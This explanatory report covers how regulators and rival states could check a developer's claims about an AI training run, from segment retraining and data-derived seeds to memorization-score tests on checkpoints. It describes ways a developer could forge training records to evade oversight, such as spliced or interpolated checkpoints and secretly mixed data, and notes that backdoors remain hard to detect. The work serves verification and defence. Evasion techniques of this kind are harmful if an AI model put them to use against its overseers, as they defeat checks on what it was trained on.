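# Cheap first checks on AI training runs before costly retraining

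## Why training runs are checked, and why retraining is expensive

A training run is the computation that turns an untrained neural network into a working AI model. The network has a fixed structure and a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, which determine how the model responds to any input. The weights usually start out random, and training changes them a little at a time. In each step the software takes a small group of examples from the training data (a batch) and measures how badly the model predicts them. This measure is the loss. The software then computes the gradient of the loss, which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a short distance the opposite way:

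new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets how far each update, called a gradient step, moves the model's weights. An epoch is one full pass through the training data.

Large models need many of these steps. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes runs that used hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and made thousands or millions of updates. Developers save checkpoints during training, partly so they can resume an interrupted run. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at one point in training. Where the training method needs it, the checkpoint also includes the optimizer state, which is a set of running totals that influence the size of the next step. A segment is the stretch of training between two consecutive checkpoints.

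An outside observer can learn little about a training run by looking at the data center. Shavit points out that training a beneficial model requires the same hardware as training one for criminal misuse, and that the two runs differ at most in code and data. To tell them apart, an observer has to rely on the developer's account or find a way to check it.

### Who needs to check a run

The developer is the party that trained the model and makes claims about the training run. A verifier, which could be a regulator, an auditor or another state, checks those claims. A regulator might have rules on total computing, the kind of data used or the share of training steps that use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but it couldn't enforce them without knowing what happened during the run.

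In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement urging the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories wrote that such tools do not yet exist, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, with lower scores being better. He also published OpenAI's own log-perplexity figures in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, giving about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91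 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for recent models. These figures come from a held-out dataset, which is text the developer keeps out of training. A model that had already seen the text would score better than it should, so outsiders would need to know what was in the training data before they could rely on the figures. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relayed Reuters' observation that Pachocki had not specified who would verify the milestone.

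Eight days later Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its latest model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for legislation that would block the training of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator at the newsletter Tech Trenches believed that Anthropic had moved something but objected that outsiders could not audit the dates, because nobody outside the company had seen the original start date or would see the new one.

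AI companies are preparing to bring in external auditors, though mostly for work other than checking training runs. In early December, the White House said that the signatories of its voluntary AI accord had agreed to hire an external auditor of model safety by the end of the month (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Evaluators typically give a finished model questions or scenarios and study its responses, but researchers told NPR that the results often fail to predict real-world behaviour (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) argues that auditors who also knew the training data could target their tests better. However, a developer that reports its own data can falsify the report.

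States have the least reason to take each other's word. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training. Verification is a key part of the proposal because the parties do not trust each other. *Proving the Negative*, published in War on the Rocks, considers a milder agreement in which the two countries would declare large runs in advance and allow monitoring of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides verification into confirming that declared computing served its declared purpose and confirming that no large undeclared use took place. Retraining helps only with declared runs, because a verifier cannot repeat a secret run on hidden chips.

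### Shavit's monitoring proposal

Shavit proposed one of the more complete designs for such a system. Firmware on each AI chip would occasionally, at random moments, copy the part of the model's weights in its memory and store a hash of it. A hash is a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find a different set of weights with the same one. The timing must be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in false weights just beforehand. The developer would also keep a training transcript for every run, containing the data in order, the code and settings, the random seeds and the checkpoints. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips, read the stored hashes and demand a transcript that accounts for each one. A registry of chip owners, maintained from the factory onwards, would prevent developers from leaving chips out of the sample.

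He estimated that it would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require about 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. The estimate assumes ten million chips worldwide, and the number of inspections needed grows with the number of chips.

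The design is still a proposal, and Baker and colleagues caution that many verification technologies of this sort have yet to be built or stress-tested. It also leaves open the hard question of how the verifier can establish that a transcript is true once the developer has handed it over to match a hash.

### Four obstacles to full retraining

The verifier's most direct test is to retrain the model in full, following the transcript from the first step to the last, and compare the resulting weights with the declared ones. Shavit gives four reasons why this is unworkable.

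Confidentiality is one obstacle to repeating a run, because the verifier needs the training data, the settings and the weights, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside. The developer would load the secret material there, software would check it against hashes submitted earlier, and only the verdict would leave the cluster. He concedes that maintaining such clusters may be quite difficult. Arms control offers a discouraging precedent. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, the United States asked for seven, and the negotiations ended without a comprehensive ban. According to an article in War on the Rocks, other differences also remained, but inspections gave each side both assurance and an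 opportunity for espionage. AI verification is likely to face the same tension, according to the article, because each additional assurance may expose strategically valuable information.

Retraining also costs as much as the original run. Choi and colleagues observe that a government that routinely retrained models for its audits would need as much computing as all AI developers combined. Even a fraction of that cost affects whether a regime is adopted at all. Shavit expects developers to accept an overhead of 1 percent on their training budget much more readily than one of 20 percent.

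Because of hardware noise, even an honest verifier with unlimited funds would not get the same weights by repeating a training run. Chips and low-level software introduce tiny variations into the arithmetic, and these accumulate because each step builds on the one before. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) measured the effect on a small image classifier trained for 200 epochs, or 78,000 steps. They repeated the run with the same starting weights, batches and settings. The distance between the original and repeated models was about 95 percent of the distance between two models trained independently from different starting points. When they repeated only single steps, the error was about 0.1 percent of that distance. Forcing the software to use deterministic operations reduced the figure for the full run from 95 to 57 percent, but it required much more computation and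 lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. It did not reduce the figure for a larger classifier. Both models are tiny by present standards, and the percentages will not carry over to a large language model. But because noise accumulates, a mismatch at the end of a long repeated run is very weak evidence of cheating.

A match can also mislead, because the developer may be able to construct a second, false transcript that leads to exactly the same weights. In Shavit's simplest example, the developer claims that the weights on the chip were the random starting values and that no training had yet taken place. Retraining would appear to confirm this, because the false transcript contains no training steps to repeat.

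### Repeating one segment at a time

Repeating only short stretches of training takes the verifier less compute and introduces less noise. Jia and colleagues based proof-of-learning, their verification scheme, on this observation.

1. During training the developer saves a checkpoint every so many steps. The developer also records which examples went into each batch, hashes of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate.
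2. The developer encrypts this record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it, if possible with a timestamp. This prevents anyone else from copying the record and claiming to have published it first.
3. The verifier examines the starting weights. They must look like a draw from the random distribution that the developer named, or else come from an earlier model with a valid record of its own.
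4. The verifier measures how far the weights moved in each segment and selects, for every epoch, the few segments with the largest movement.
5. For each selected segment the verifier loads the starting checkpoint, obtains the declared data, checks them against the hashes and repeats the training steps.
6. The verifier compares the result with the declared end checkpoint and rejects the record if the two lie too far apart.

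Steps 5 and 6 together are segment retraining. Jia and colleagues chose the segments where the weights changed most because updates in real training tend to be small, while someone who fakes checkpoints with little computation will probably leave conspicuous jumps between them. The saving depends on segment length. In their experiments an epoch had 390 steps, so with a checkpoint every 39 steps, a verifier who retrained one segment per epoch would repeat a tenth of the run. Shorter segments also accumulate less noise, but they require more checkpoints, and Shavit says each checkpoint of a large model may take up terabytes.

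How far apart is too far? A raw distance between two sets of weights means little, because it depends on the size of the model and the length of the segment. Jia and colleagues divided it by the distance between two independently trained models. Choi and colleagues use a measure from the later literature that needs no second model and compares the discrepancy with the distance that the weights travelled during the segment. If A is the starting checkpoint, B the declared end checkpoint and B′ the end point that the verifier reaches by repeating the segment, the normalized reproduction error is

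error = ‖B′ − B‖ ÷ ½ (‖B′ − A‖ + ‖B − A‖)

where the double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance, calculated over all the weights at once. Suppose that the weights moved 10 units in the developer's run and 10 units in the repetition, and that the two end points lie 0.2 units apart. The error is then 0.02. If the repetition had instead moved at right angles to the declared movement, the end points would lie about 14.1 units apart and the error would be 1.41. It can never exceed 2, the value for movement in exactly opposite directions.

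A segment passes if its error stays below the tolerance, the largest difference that the verifier attributes to hardware noise. Raising the tolerance means rejecting fewer honest segments but letting more forgeries through. Shavit notes that later papers demonstrated false records that could pass the original scheme, and that proof-of-learning methods were still heuristic in 2023, with no proof of security.

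### Proving work and proving data

Jia and colleagues addressed a narrower problem than the one regulators face. Their main case is an ownership dispute in which someone steals a finished model and claims to have trained it. The thief has the final weights and perhaps the training data, but lacks the intermediate checkpoints and the random choices made during training. A record showing that somebody did the training is good enough for this purpose if forging it costs at least as much as training the model, because theft then saves the thief nothing.

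A developer under regulation has usually done the training, and nobody doubts it. The verifier wants to know whether the developer used only the data it declared or, say, left a collection of hacking tools off the list. Such a developer is much better equipped to forge a transcript than the thief, because it knows the true transcript and can start from there. It may also be willing to spend more on the forgery than the run itself cost. Shavit gives the example of a developer paying double to train a forbidden model undetected, and considers this version of the problem strictly harder.

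Choi and colleagues call the task proof-of-training-data and divide it into two conditions. A transcript is faithful if its checkpoints could result from training on the declared data. It is unique if the developer cannot find a different dataset that would lead to the same final weights through legitimate training. Segment retraining tests faithfulness but can do little to establish uniqueness, which requires restrictions on what counts as a legitimate run, such as committing to the order of the data before training begins.

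They also concentrate on transcripts that are false in a substantial fraction of the data, because any check that uses much less compute than the original run will almost certainly miss a transcript that is false in only a few data points. Such methods therefore probably can't check compliance with a rule against training on one particular document, but they may be able to do so for a rule against training on a large body of such documents.

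### The developer who fears detection

A verifier that checks only a sample of segments may miss a false one. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on the kind of cheat the verifier expects. Shavit and Choi et al. both assume what cryptographers call a covert adversary, meaning a developer that would gain from breaking the rules but will do so only if it can probably still appear compliant. The verifier can deter such a developer without catching every violation, as long as detection is likely enough to make cheating too risky. Shavit would also treat a refusal to cooperate as an indication of guilt, as in a financial audit.

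The deterrent is stronger because the developer has to submit its transcript without knowing which tests the verifier will run. Shavit suggests that verifiers keep some of their methods secret, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does.

The assumption that the risk of discovery deters violations is more plausible for a company that could lose its licence than for some states. A government might be willing to be caught if it could finish the run and believed that a short lead in AI would bring a lasting and decisive advantage. Sampling would be just as likely to find the violation but would no longer deter it, so the verifier would need to find it early enough for others to respond.

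Even against a covert adversary, segment retraining alone leaves a large gap, because it takes so much computing that a verifier can retrain only a small share of the segments, and a developer might risk falsifying a few of the others. Shavit therefore called for less exact checks that need less computing. These would establish only limited properties of a run and could prompt more demanding checks where needed. Choi and colleagues took up the idea with tests light enough to run on every segment. In their experiments on two language models, the added computing could be as low as 1.3 percent of the original run. The verifier can then screen the whole run with one or more such tests and retrain only the few segments they flag. A flag may result from fraud, an honest fault in the record, or an unusual stretch of training, and only retraining can tell these apart.

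## Choosing the property to check and fixing the record in advance

A screen checks a training run against a claim, but many claims about training data are too vague to check. On 29 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Such a summary may list web pages, books and computer code as training sources, but a verifier can't test it until someone turns it into a numerical claim, such as that code made up no more than 5 percent of the training text.

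Before choosing a test, the verifier has to decide how large a deviation from the record it needs to catch, because tests on small samples miss very small ones. Under the formal definition in Choi and colleagues, a verification method must very probably reject a transcript that names any dataset but the true one, even if the two differ by a single sentence. A test on a small sample cannot do that. Suppose a segment contains 100,000 documents and the verifier draws 1,000. If the developer skipped 5 percent of the documents, the sample will contain about 50 skipped ones. If the developer skipped only one, the sample has a 1 percent chance of including it, and even then the result for a single document is noisy.

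### Six claims and the deviations that break them

In an appendix, Choi and colleagues list six uses for a training transcript and define what a successful test would detect for each. In the table below, n is the number of declared training examples, and k and c are limits that the verifier sets to suit its rule. The last column is an inference from what a sample of the declared data can contain.

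| Claim | Deviation that breaks it | Could a small sample of the declared data reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned from no disallowed kind of data | kn further examples of that kind, on top of the n declared | No, the record omits them |
| There was no more training than declared | Training on more than kn examples, with k above 1 | Not directly; the excess has to show in the weights or the computing used |
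| Training started from random weights | Any earlier training, however long | No sample needed; the verifier checks the starting weights themselves |
| There was no less training than declared | Training on fewer than cn examples, with c below 1 | Yes, if the shortfall is more than tiny |
| The model did not learn from one particular example | One example | Almost never |
| The model has no backdoor | A few examples, or a slight edit to the weights | Almost never |

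Sampling works best against a developer that overstates its training. The skipped examples are all in the record, so the verifier can draw some and check whether the saved checkpoints show traces of them. Such a test could support a rule that requires safety training, but the verifier would have to set c for the safety data alone. Otherwise, if those data make up 1 percent of the run, a developer could drop them all and still complete 99 percent of the declared training.

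Undeclared extra data are harder to find, and for many regulators they matter more. They leave indirect traces, such as weights that moved further than usual in one segment, and smaller additions leave fainter traces. Choi and colleagues concede that their defences would miss a modest amount added within a few segments. A regulator worried about cyber-exploit code would therefore need to know roughly how much of it gives a model a dangerous capability. The appendix does not specify k, and the answer probably varies by capability.

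A backdoor is a hidden weakness that makes a model misbehave on some improbable input. The appendix describes a different aim for backdoors, which is to let an auditor with the transcript find them by examining the code and data. The auditor must search the whole dataset, and the search is worth little unless the transcript is true. Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors or copyright violations, because both can involve very little data.

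Unlike most claims about a training run, the claim about starting weights can be wrong by any amount. A developer could present a fully trained model as a random draw to hide months of work, or copy someone else's model to save computing. The check still covers only one checkpoint, and it can be exact if a rule specifies what the starting weights must be.

### Compute thresholds in law

The EU AI Act already sets a threshold for total training compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps such as one multiplication). According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August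 2026. The Commission can change the threshold. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

California and New York have enacted laws with a threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to a comparison by KPMG (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, still a bill in the US House of Representatives, would also cover only developers training models above 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

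A threshold also determines how precise a test has to be. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, so for a model of fixed size the total rises in proportion to the data. A developer that declares 8 × 10²⁵ operations but trained on 25 percent more data than it declared has reached the 10²⁶ threshold. One that declares 5 × 10²⁵ would have to hide as much training as it declared to get there. A crude test is therefore good enough unless the declared total is close to the threshold, where the test must be much more precise, whether the verifier works from the transcript or from power use, network traffic and chip counters.

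The European rule counts cumulative computation, so the starting weights matter too. If a developer passes off a trained model as randomly initialized, its declared total may be far too low even if every operation it declares is genuine.

The published tests all used far smaller training runs. The main test model in Choi and colleagues had 124 million weights and trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, that took roughly 6.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a millionth of the European threshold.

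### Faithfulness and uniqueness

The verifier relies on the transcript whichever property it checks, so a false transcript must be hard to produce. Segment retraining can expose an unfaithful transcript, one whose checkpoints could not have come from the declared data.

A failure of uniqueness is worse for the verifier, because retraining every segment would only confirm the false record. Researchers have described two ways to construct such a record with little compute. The forger can pick "random" starting weights that are close to the desired end point, since some such weights would still pass statistical tests of randomness. The forger can also manipulate the data. Each batch moves the weights in a direction that depends on its examples, so someone who knows the current weights can search for a batch that moves them towards the chosen end point. Adding faint noise to ordinary examples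 can be enough, and so can carefully reordering unaltered ones.

### Deriving the seed from the data

Both forgeries depend on free choices that an honest developer doesn't need. Choi and colleagues remove those choices by having the dataset determine the random seed, the number from which the software generates everything random in the run.

1. The developer assembles the complete dataset and computes a hash of each example.
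2. The developer joins these hashes in a fixed order, adds a 32-bit number of its own choice, and hashes the result. This gives the seed.
3. Two public pseudorandom generators, programs that expand a seed into a long random-looking sequence that anyone can reproduce, turn the seed into the starting weights and into an order for the data.
4. The developer sets aside the last examples in that order as validation data, which the model never trains on, and trains on the rest.
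5. The verifier later recomputes the seed from the data, or from the hashes alone, and checks that it yields the declared starting weights and order.

In symbols, with H for the hash function, d₁ to dₐ for the examples, r for the developer's number and ∘ for joining strings end to end,

seed = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r )

The number r lets the developer repeat an experiment with a fresh random draw. Trying all of its roughly 4.3 billion possible values would not help a forger get the order it wants, because the number of possible orders for even 1,000 examples has 2,568 digits. If the developer hands over the seed before training starts, the verifier also knows that the dataset was complete by then.

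If the developer deletes an embarrassing file from the record after the run, or even changes a comma, the record's hash changes completely, and so does the seed. The generators then return different starting weights and an unrelated data order. The run in the main experiment of Choi and colleagues had 18 segments, so a new order would put about 94 percent of the documents in a different segment from the one where the real run used them. The verifier can detect this statistically, because a checkpoint bears stronger traces of the data used just before it than of other training data. This works only if the developer saves at least two checkpoints per epoch, because with one segment per epoch every possible order would put every example in the same segment.

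The scheme also defeats batches designed to steer the weights, because the forger has to choose the data before the weights exist, and any later change to the data reshuffles all of it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that examples that could push the weights in a chosen direction from almost any position would get around this, but they know of no way to make them.

For a linear model, a forger could keep drawing new seeds until an honest-looking run ended at the right weights, because the loss surface is a single bowl and training ends near the bottom wherever it starts. Larger networks have many equally good end points. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes, and a layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orderings. Reordering the starting weights reorders the final weights in the same way, and the usual random draws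 make every ordering equally likely. If the reordered end points lie far apart, a forger would therefore need an impossible number of training runs to hit a particular one. This argument is informal, and Choi and colleagues have not proved that the condition holds for real networks. A verifier could test it on a particular model by reordering the final weights and measuring the distances. The argument also treats the hash as a perfectly random function, which no real hash is.

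A developer who plans ahead can exploit a more practical gap by declaring one dataset, deriving the seed from it, and secretly mixing in batches from another dataset throughout the run. The starting weights and the order of the declared data will still match the seed, and only tests of faithfulness can expose the undeclared extra data.

Developers that receive their data in instalments can derive a new seed for each one, as long as each instalment is large enough that no one could guess the order. Reinforcement learning does not fit the scheme, because its data do not exist before training.

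### Opening one part of the record

If the seed is built from a plain list of hashes, a verifier who wants to confirm one document out of a billion needs all the other hashes to rebuild it, or about 32 gigabytes at 32 bytes each. Choi and colleagues suggest building the seed from a Merkle tree instead, so that the developer can reveal only the data the verifier needs.

To build the tree, the developer hashes every document, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. Take four documents with hashes h₁ to h₄:

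A = H(h₁ ∘ h₂), B = H(h₃ ∘ h₄), root = H(A ∘ B)

To open the third document, the developer supplies the document along with h₄ and A. The verifier hashes the document, combines that hash with h₄ to get B, combines A with B, and compares the result with the root it received earlier. A substituted document would give a different root. For a billion documents, the developer has to supply 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

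Together, the tree and the seed let the verifier check a sample of the documents. Once the verifier has the root, the developer's number r and the number of documents, it can work out which documents belong in a given segment and demand a random thousand of them. The developer can't influence which ones are picked, and the rest of the dataset stays private.

Opening a document shows the verifier that it was in the committed dataset, but not that training used it. It is also difficult to prove that a file was absent from the dataset. A verifier with the full list of hashes could search for the hash of a forbidden file, but changing one character of the file would defeat the search.

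### The dispute over coarse properties

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya argues against checking aggregate figures such as total training compute or the split between training and inference (running a finished model). He expects these figures to reveal little about compliance with the rules that rival states might want. His examples of such rules include keeping models' written reasoning readable to human supervisors, deploying only approved systems, and banning uses such as fraud. He thinks the hardest violation to detect is using an approved model for a banned purpose, since the weights are the approved ones and the amount of computing may match what the developer declared.

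Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every workload. The verifier would receive only hashes, and could later demand the data behind a random sample of them. The verifier could choose which property to check afterwards, and could re-examine old records with better software. This reverses the approach of starting from a precise claim. Cankaya presents the proposal as a working draft and asks readers whether it is "trying too much".

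An earlier report from the same institute, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), uses a simpler target, a limit on training compute. Such a limit at least gives both sides the same number to check. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous AI directly, perhaps by requiring international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. They judged that AI safety was too poorly understood to discuss such a rule in detail, so they used the compute limit as a proxy. They chose it mainly because it helps to show the range of verification methods, and they do not present it as the most desirable rule.

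Verification between rival states would still take time, and Scher and Thiergart themselves call it difficult. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues find that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements, such as those to pool resources for a shared goal. They judge that rules on data-center computing can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. The narrow approach can start sooner in domestic regulation, where a regulator can require a transcript and the developer only has to fix its seeds and data order and keep its records.

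How useful a coarse property is depends on the rule. Under a statute that applies above 10²⁶ operations, total compute determines whether a developer has any duties, so Cankaya's objection matters little. The objection is decisive against a ban on particular uses. It will also become stronger if better algorithms keep getting more capability from the same amount of compute, as Harack and colleagues assume they may, because a fixed threshold will then become a worse indicator of risk.

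The two approaches are partly compatible. If a developer commits to its entire transcript and keeps the underlying data, the verifier can check total compute now and other properties of the training later. But evidence of how the finished model was used has to be captured while the model is running.

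## Tests on saved checkpoints

Once the developer has committed to its transcript, the verifier can test whether the saved checkpoints fit the declared data. Choi and colleagues designed the most developed screen for this. The verifier measures each checkpoint's loss on a small sample of text, without repeating any training. A language model predicts text from its latest batches slightly better than similar text it never trained on, so the losses reveal traces of recent training data. This advantage fades as training goes on.

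### Why recent data leave a trace

A gradient step lowers the loss on one batch of examples. Some of the improvement carries over to other text, because the batch contains grammar and facts that recur elsewhere. The rest is small-scale overfitting, which helps only on the examples in the batch. Later steps train on other batches and do little to preserve the overfitting, so the loss on the old examples drifts back towards the loss on unseen text.

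Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, studied this fading under AdamW, the dominant optimizer in language-model pretraining. At every step AdamW shrinks all the weights by a tiny fraction and then adds the new update. The final weights are therefore a weighted average of all the updates, and the share of the update from step i is

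share(i) = a(i) × [1 − a(i+1)] × [1 − a(i+2)] × … × [1 − a(T)]

where T is the last step and a is the learning rate multiplied by the weight decay, the setting that determines how fast the weights shrink. If a is 0.0001 throughout, an update's share falls to about 37 percent of its original size after 10,000 further steps. An update made at a learning rate near zero has almost no share, however recent it is.

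The formula leaves out a second cause of fading. As the weights keep changing, an earlier update that lowered the loss on a batch may no longer help. With a correction for this effect, the predicted curves correlated with the measured ones at about 0.98 for models of up to 3.3 billion weights.

### The memorization score

To measure the trace of one example, Choi and colleagues compare the loss on it with the loss on the held-back validation data:

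memorization score = average validation loss − loss on the example

Because the seed selects the validation data, the developer cannot pick them to suit the result.

A single score reflects both memorization and difficulty, because some texts are harder to predict than others. The tests therefore rely mainly on the change in the score from one checkpoint to the next. Suppose the average validation loss is 3.30 before a segment and 3.25 after it, while the loss on a difficult passage falls from 3.50 to 3.30. The passage's score rises from −0.20 to −0.05. The passage is still harder to predict than average, but the change of +0.15, which equals the improvement on the passage (0.20) minus the general improvement (0.05), suggests that the model trained on it during the segment.

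Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences and use it to separate a policy's effect from a general trend. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models to estimate how much training on a batch improves a model's predictions of that batch. It isolates the effect of training as long as the loss on trained and untrained text would have changed in parallel without that training, which is reasonable to assume if the validation data are drawn at random from the same dataset as the training data.

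### Testing the declared order

If a developer declares the true data for a segment, most of those examples should show a larger change in score at the segment's end checkpoint than examples from elsewhere in the run. The data-order test turns this expectation into a probability:

1. The verifier draws random examples from the whole training set and finds the median change in score at the checkpoint.
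2. It then draws n examples from the data declared for the segment.
3. It counts how many of these exceed the median. Call this number t.

If the declared data had no special connection with the segment, each example would have an even chance of exceeding the median, like a coin toss. The probability of getting t or more would be

P = [C(n, t) + C(n, t+1) + … + C(n, n)] ÷ 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k examples from n. With 100 examples, about 50 should exceed the median by chance. A count of 65 or more has a probability of about 0.2 percent, so the verifier can conclude that the checkpoint fits the declared data better than a random order.

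A low probability favours the developer here, so an honest segment fails when its signal is too weak or the sample is too small. Suppose 60 percent of the examples in an honest segment exceed the median, and the verifier wants a probability below 5 percent. With 100 examples, at least 59 must exceed the median, and the segment will fall short about 38 percent of the time. With 1,000 examples, it will almost never fail. The calculation also assumes the median is known exactly, so the random sample in the first step has to be reasonably large.

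Pooling the segments gives the test more power. A count of 55 out of 100 in one segment is weak evidence, because chance alone produces a count at least that high 18 percent of the time. For the same proportion across 18 segments, or at least 990 out of 1,800, the probability is about 1 in 80,000. Pooling is useful for testing whether the run as a whole followed the order set by the committed seed, but less useful for finding one false segment.

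A pass shows only that training used a good part of the declared data. Suppose 80 percent of the examples exceed the median when the developer trains on all of them. If the developer skips half of them, only about half of the skipped examples will exceed the median, so the overall figure will still be about 65 percent.

### Putting a limit on skipped data

To detect skipped data, Choi and colleagues use the lower end of the distribution. Training on an example usually raises its score, so few trained examples should be among those whose scores changed least. The verifier sets a cut-off below which, say, 10 percent of the validation examples fall, then measures what fraction of the declared examples fall below it.

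Any skipped examples should behave like validation examples, because the model trained on neither. Let s be the share of the declared data that the developer skipped, v the fraction of validation examples below the cut-off and h the fraction of trained examples below it. The fraction of declared examples below the cut-off is then

f = (1 − s) × h + s × v

The verifier can measure f and v but not h. Since h cannot be negative, f must be at least s × v, and therefore

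s ≤ f ÷ v

If 3 percent of the declared examples and 10 percent of the validation examples fall below the cut-off, the developer skipped at most 30 percent of the declared examples. The true share is probably lower, because some trained examples also fall below the cut-off. If h, the share of trained examples that do, were 1 percent, the developer would have skipped about 22 percent. With the same h, a segment in which the developer skipped nothing would still give a bound of 10 percent. A high bound is therefore a reason to retrain the segment, but it does not prove that the developer skipped anything.

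The bound is an estimate from a sample. If each example in Choi and colleagues' main experiment is 1,024 tokens long, GPT-2's maximum, a 1 percent sample of one segment contains 4,800 examples. If 3 percent fall below the cut-off, that is about 144 examples. Chance could easily move that number by 24 in either direction, which would put the bound anywhere between about 25 and 35 percent. Choi and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation with several cut-offs to confirm that the result doesn't depend on the choice.

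### Jumps in weights and validation loss

Two simpler checks need no sample of the declared training data. The weight-change check measures the straight-line distance between the weights of consecutive checkpoints and compares it with the distances in neighbouring segments. An unusually large distance may mean that the segment contained more training than the developer declared, or that the two checkpoints come from different runs. Jia and colleagues used the same measure to decide which segments to retrain.

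For the validation-loss check, the verifier calculates the average loss on the same validation sample at every checkpoint. The loss should change smoothly from one checkpoint to the next, and a sudden rise or fall is a reason to look closer.

Honest runs can also produce jumps, for instance when the developer changes the learning rate. Choi and colleagues therefore tie the permitted deviation to the retraining budget and leave the exact threshold for weight changes to future work.

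### The combined protocol

Each of these checks misses some kinds of false record, so Choi and colleagues combine them into one procedure for the whole transcript.

1. The verifier checks that the last checkpoint matches the model whose training is in question.
2. It recomputes the seed and rejects the transcript immediately if the starting weights don't match.
3. It starts an empty list of segments to retrain. For every segment it draws about 1 percent of the declared examples, measures their loss at the checkpoints before and after the segment, and runs the four tests.
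   - If the segment fails the data-order test, the verifier repeats the test with a larger sample. After a second failure it retrains the segment or rejects the transcript.
   - If the bound on skipped data is above an agreed limit, the segment goes on the list.
   - If the validation loss jumps, the segment goes on the list.
   - If the weight change differs from that of nearby segments, the segment goes on the list.
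4. The verifier adds some randomly chosen segments to the list.
5. It retrains every segment on the list and compares the results with the declared checkpoints. If any difference exceeds the tolerance, it investigates further, for instance by repeating the segment several times to measure how much honest repetitions vary.

The random segments are necessary because the weight-change check compares each segment with its neighbours. If a developer added undeclared data to every segment, the whole curve would rise and no segment would stand out. But retraining almost any segment would then expose the addition. The number of random segments to draw depends on the budget.

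If no segment fails, the verifier accepts the transcript. Choi and colleagues call their methods heuristic and do not prove that every false transcript will fail.

### What the experiments found

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million weights whose design OpenAI published in 2019. They trained it for 18,000 steps on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also tested published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. EleutherAI has released the exact order of Pythia's training data, so they had a true record to compare with.

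In the honest GPT-2 run, the average memorization score for each segment's data peaked at the checkpoint directly after that segment. The pattern also appeared when the model trained on the same data twice in different orders. It disappeared when the checkpoints were compared with a data order that the run had not used. Most individual examples showed the effect too, so a sparse random sample is enough.

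They then produced four kinds of false record. The table shows which checks revealed each kind.

| False record | Memorization tests | Weight change | Validation loss | Segment retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spliced runs: checkpoints from two runs presented as one | Yes, if the verifier compares several neighbouring checkpoints | Yes, a sharp jump at the join | No result reported | Recommended, but no result reported |
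| Interpolated checkpoints: averages of two real checkpoints in place of training | Yes | Not reliably, since small steps can replace one large jump | No, if the developer chooses the averages carefully | No result reported |
| Undeclared data on top of the declared data | No | Yes, if the addition is large and confined to a few segments | No result reported | Yes |
| Skipped data | Yes, through the bound, except in the smallest model | No result reported | No result reported | Expected to, judging by the experiment on undeclared data |

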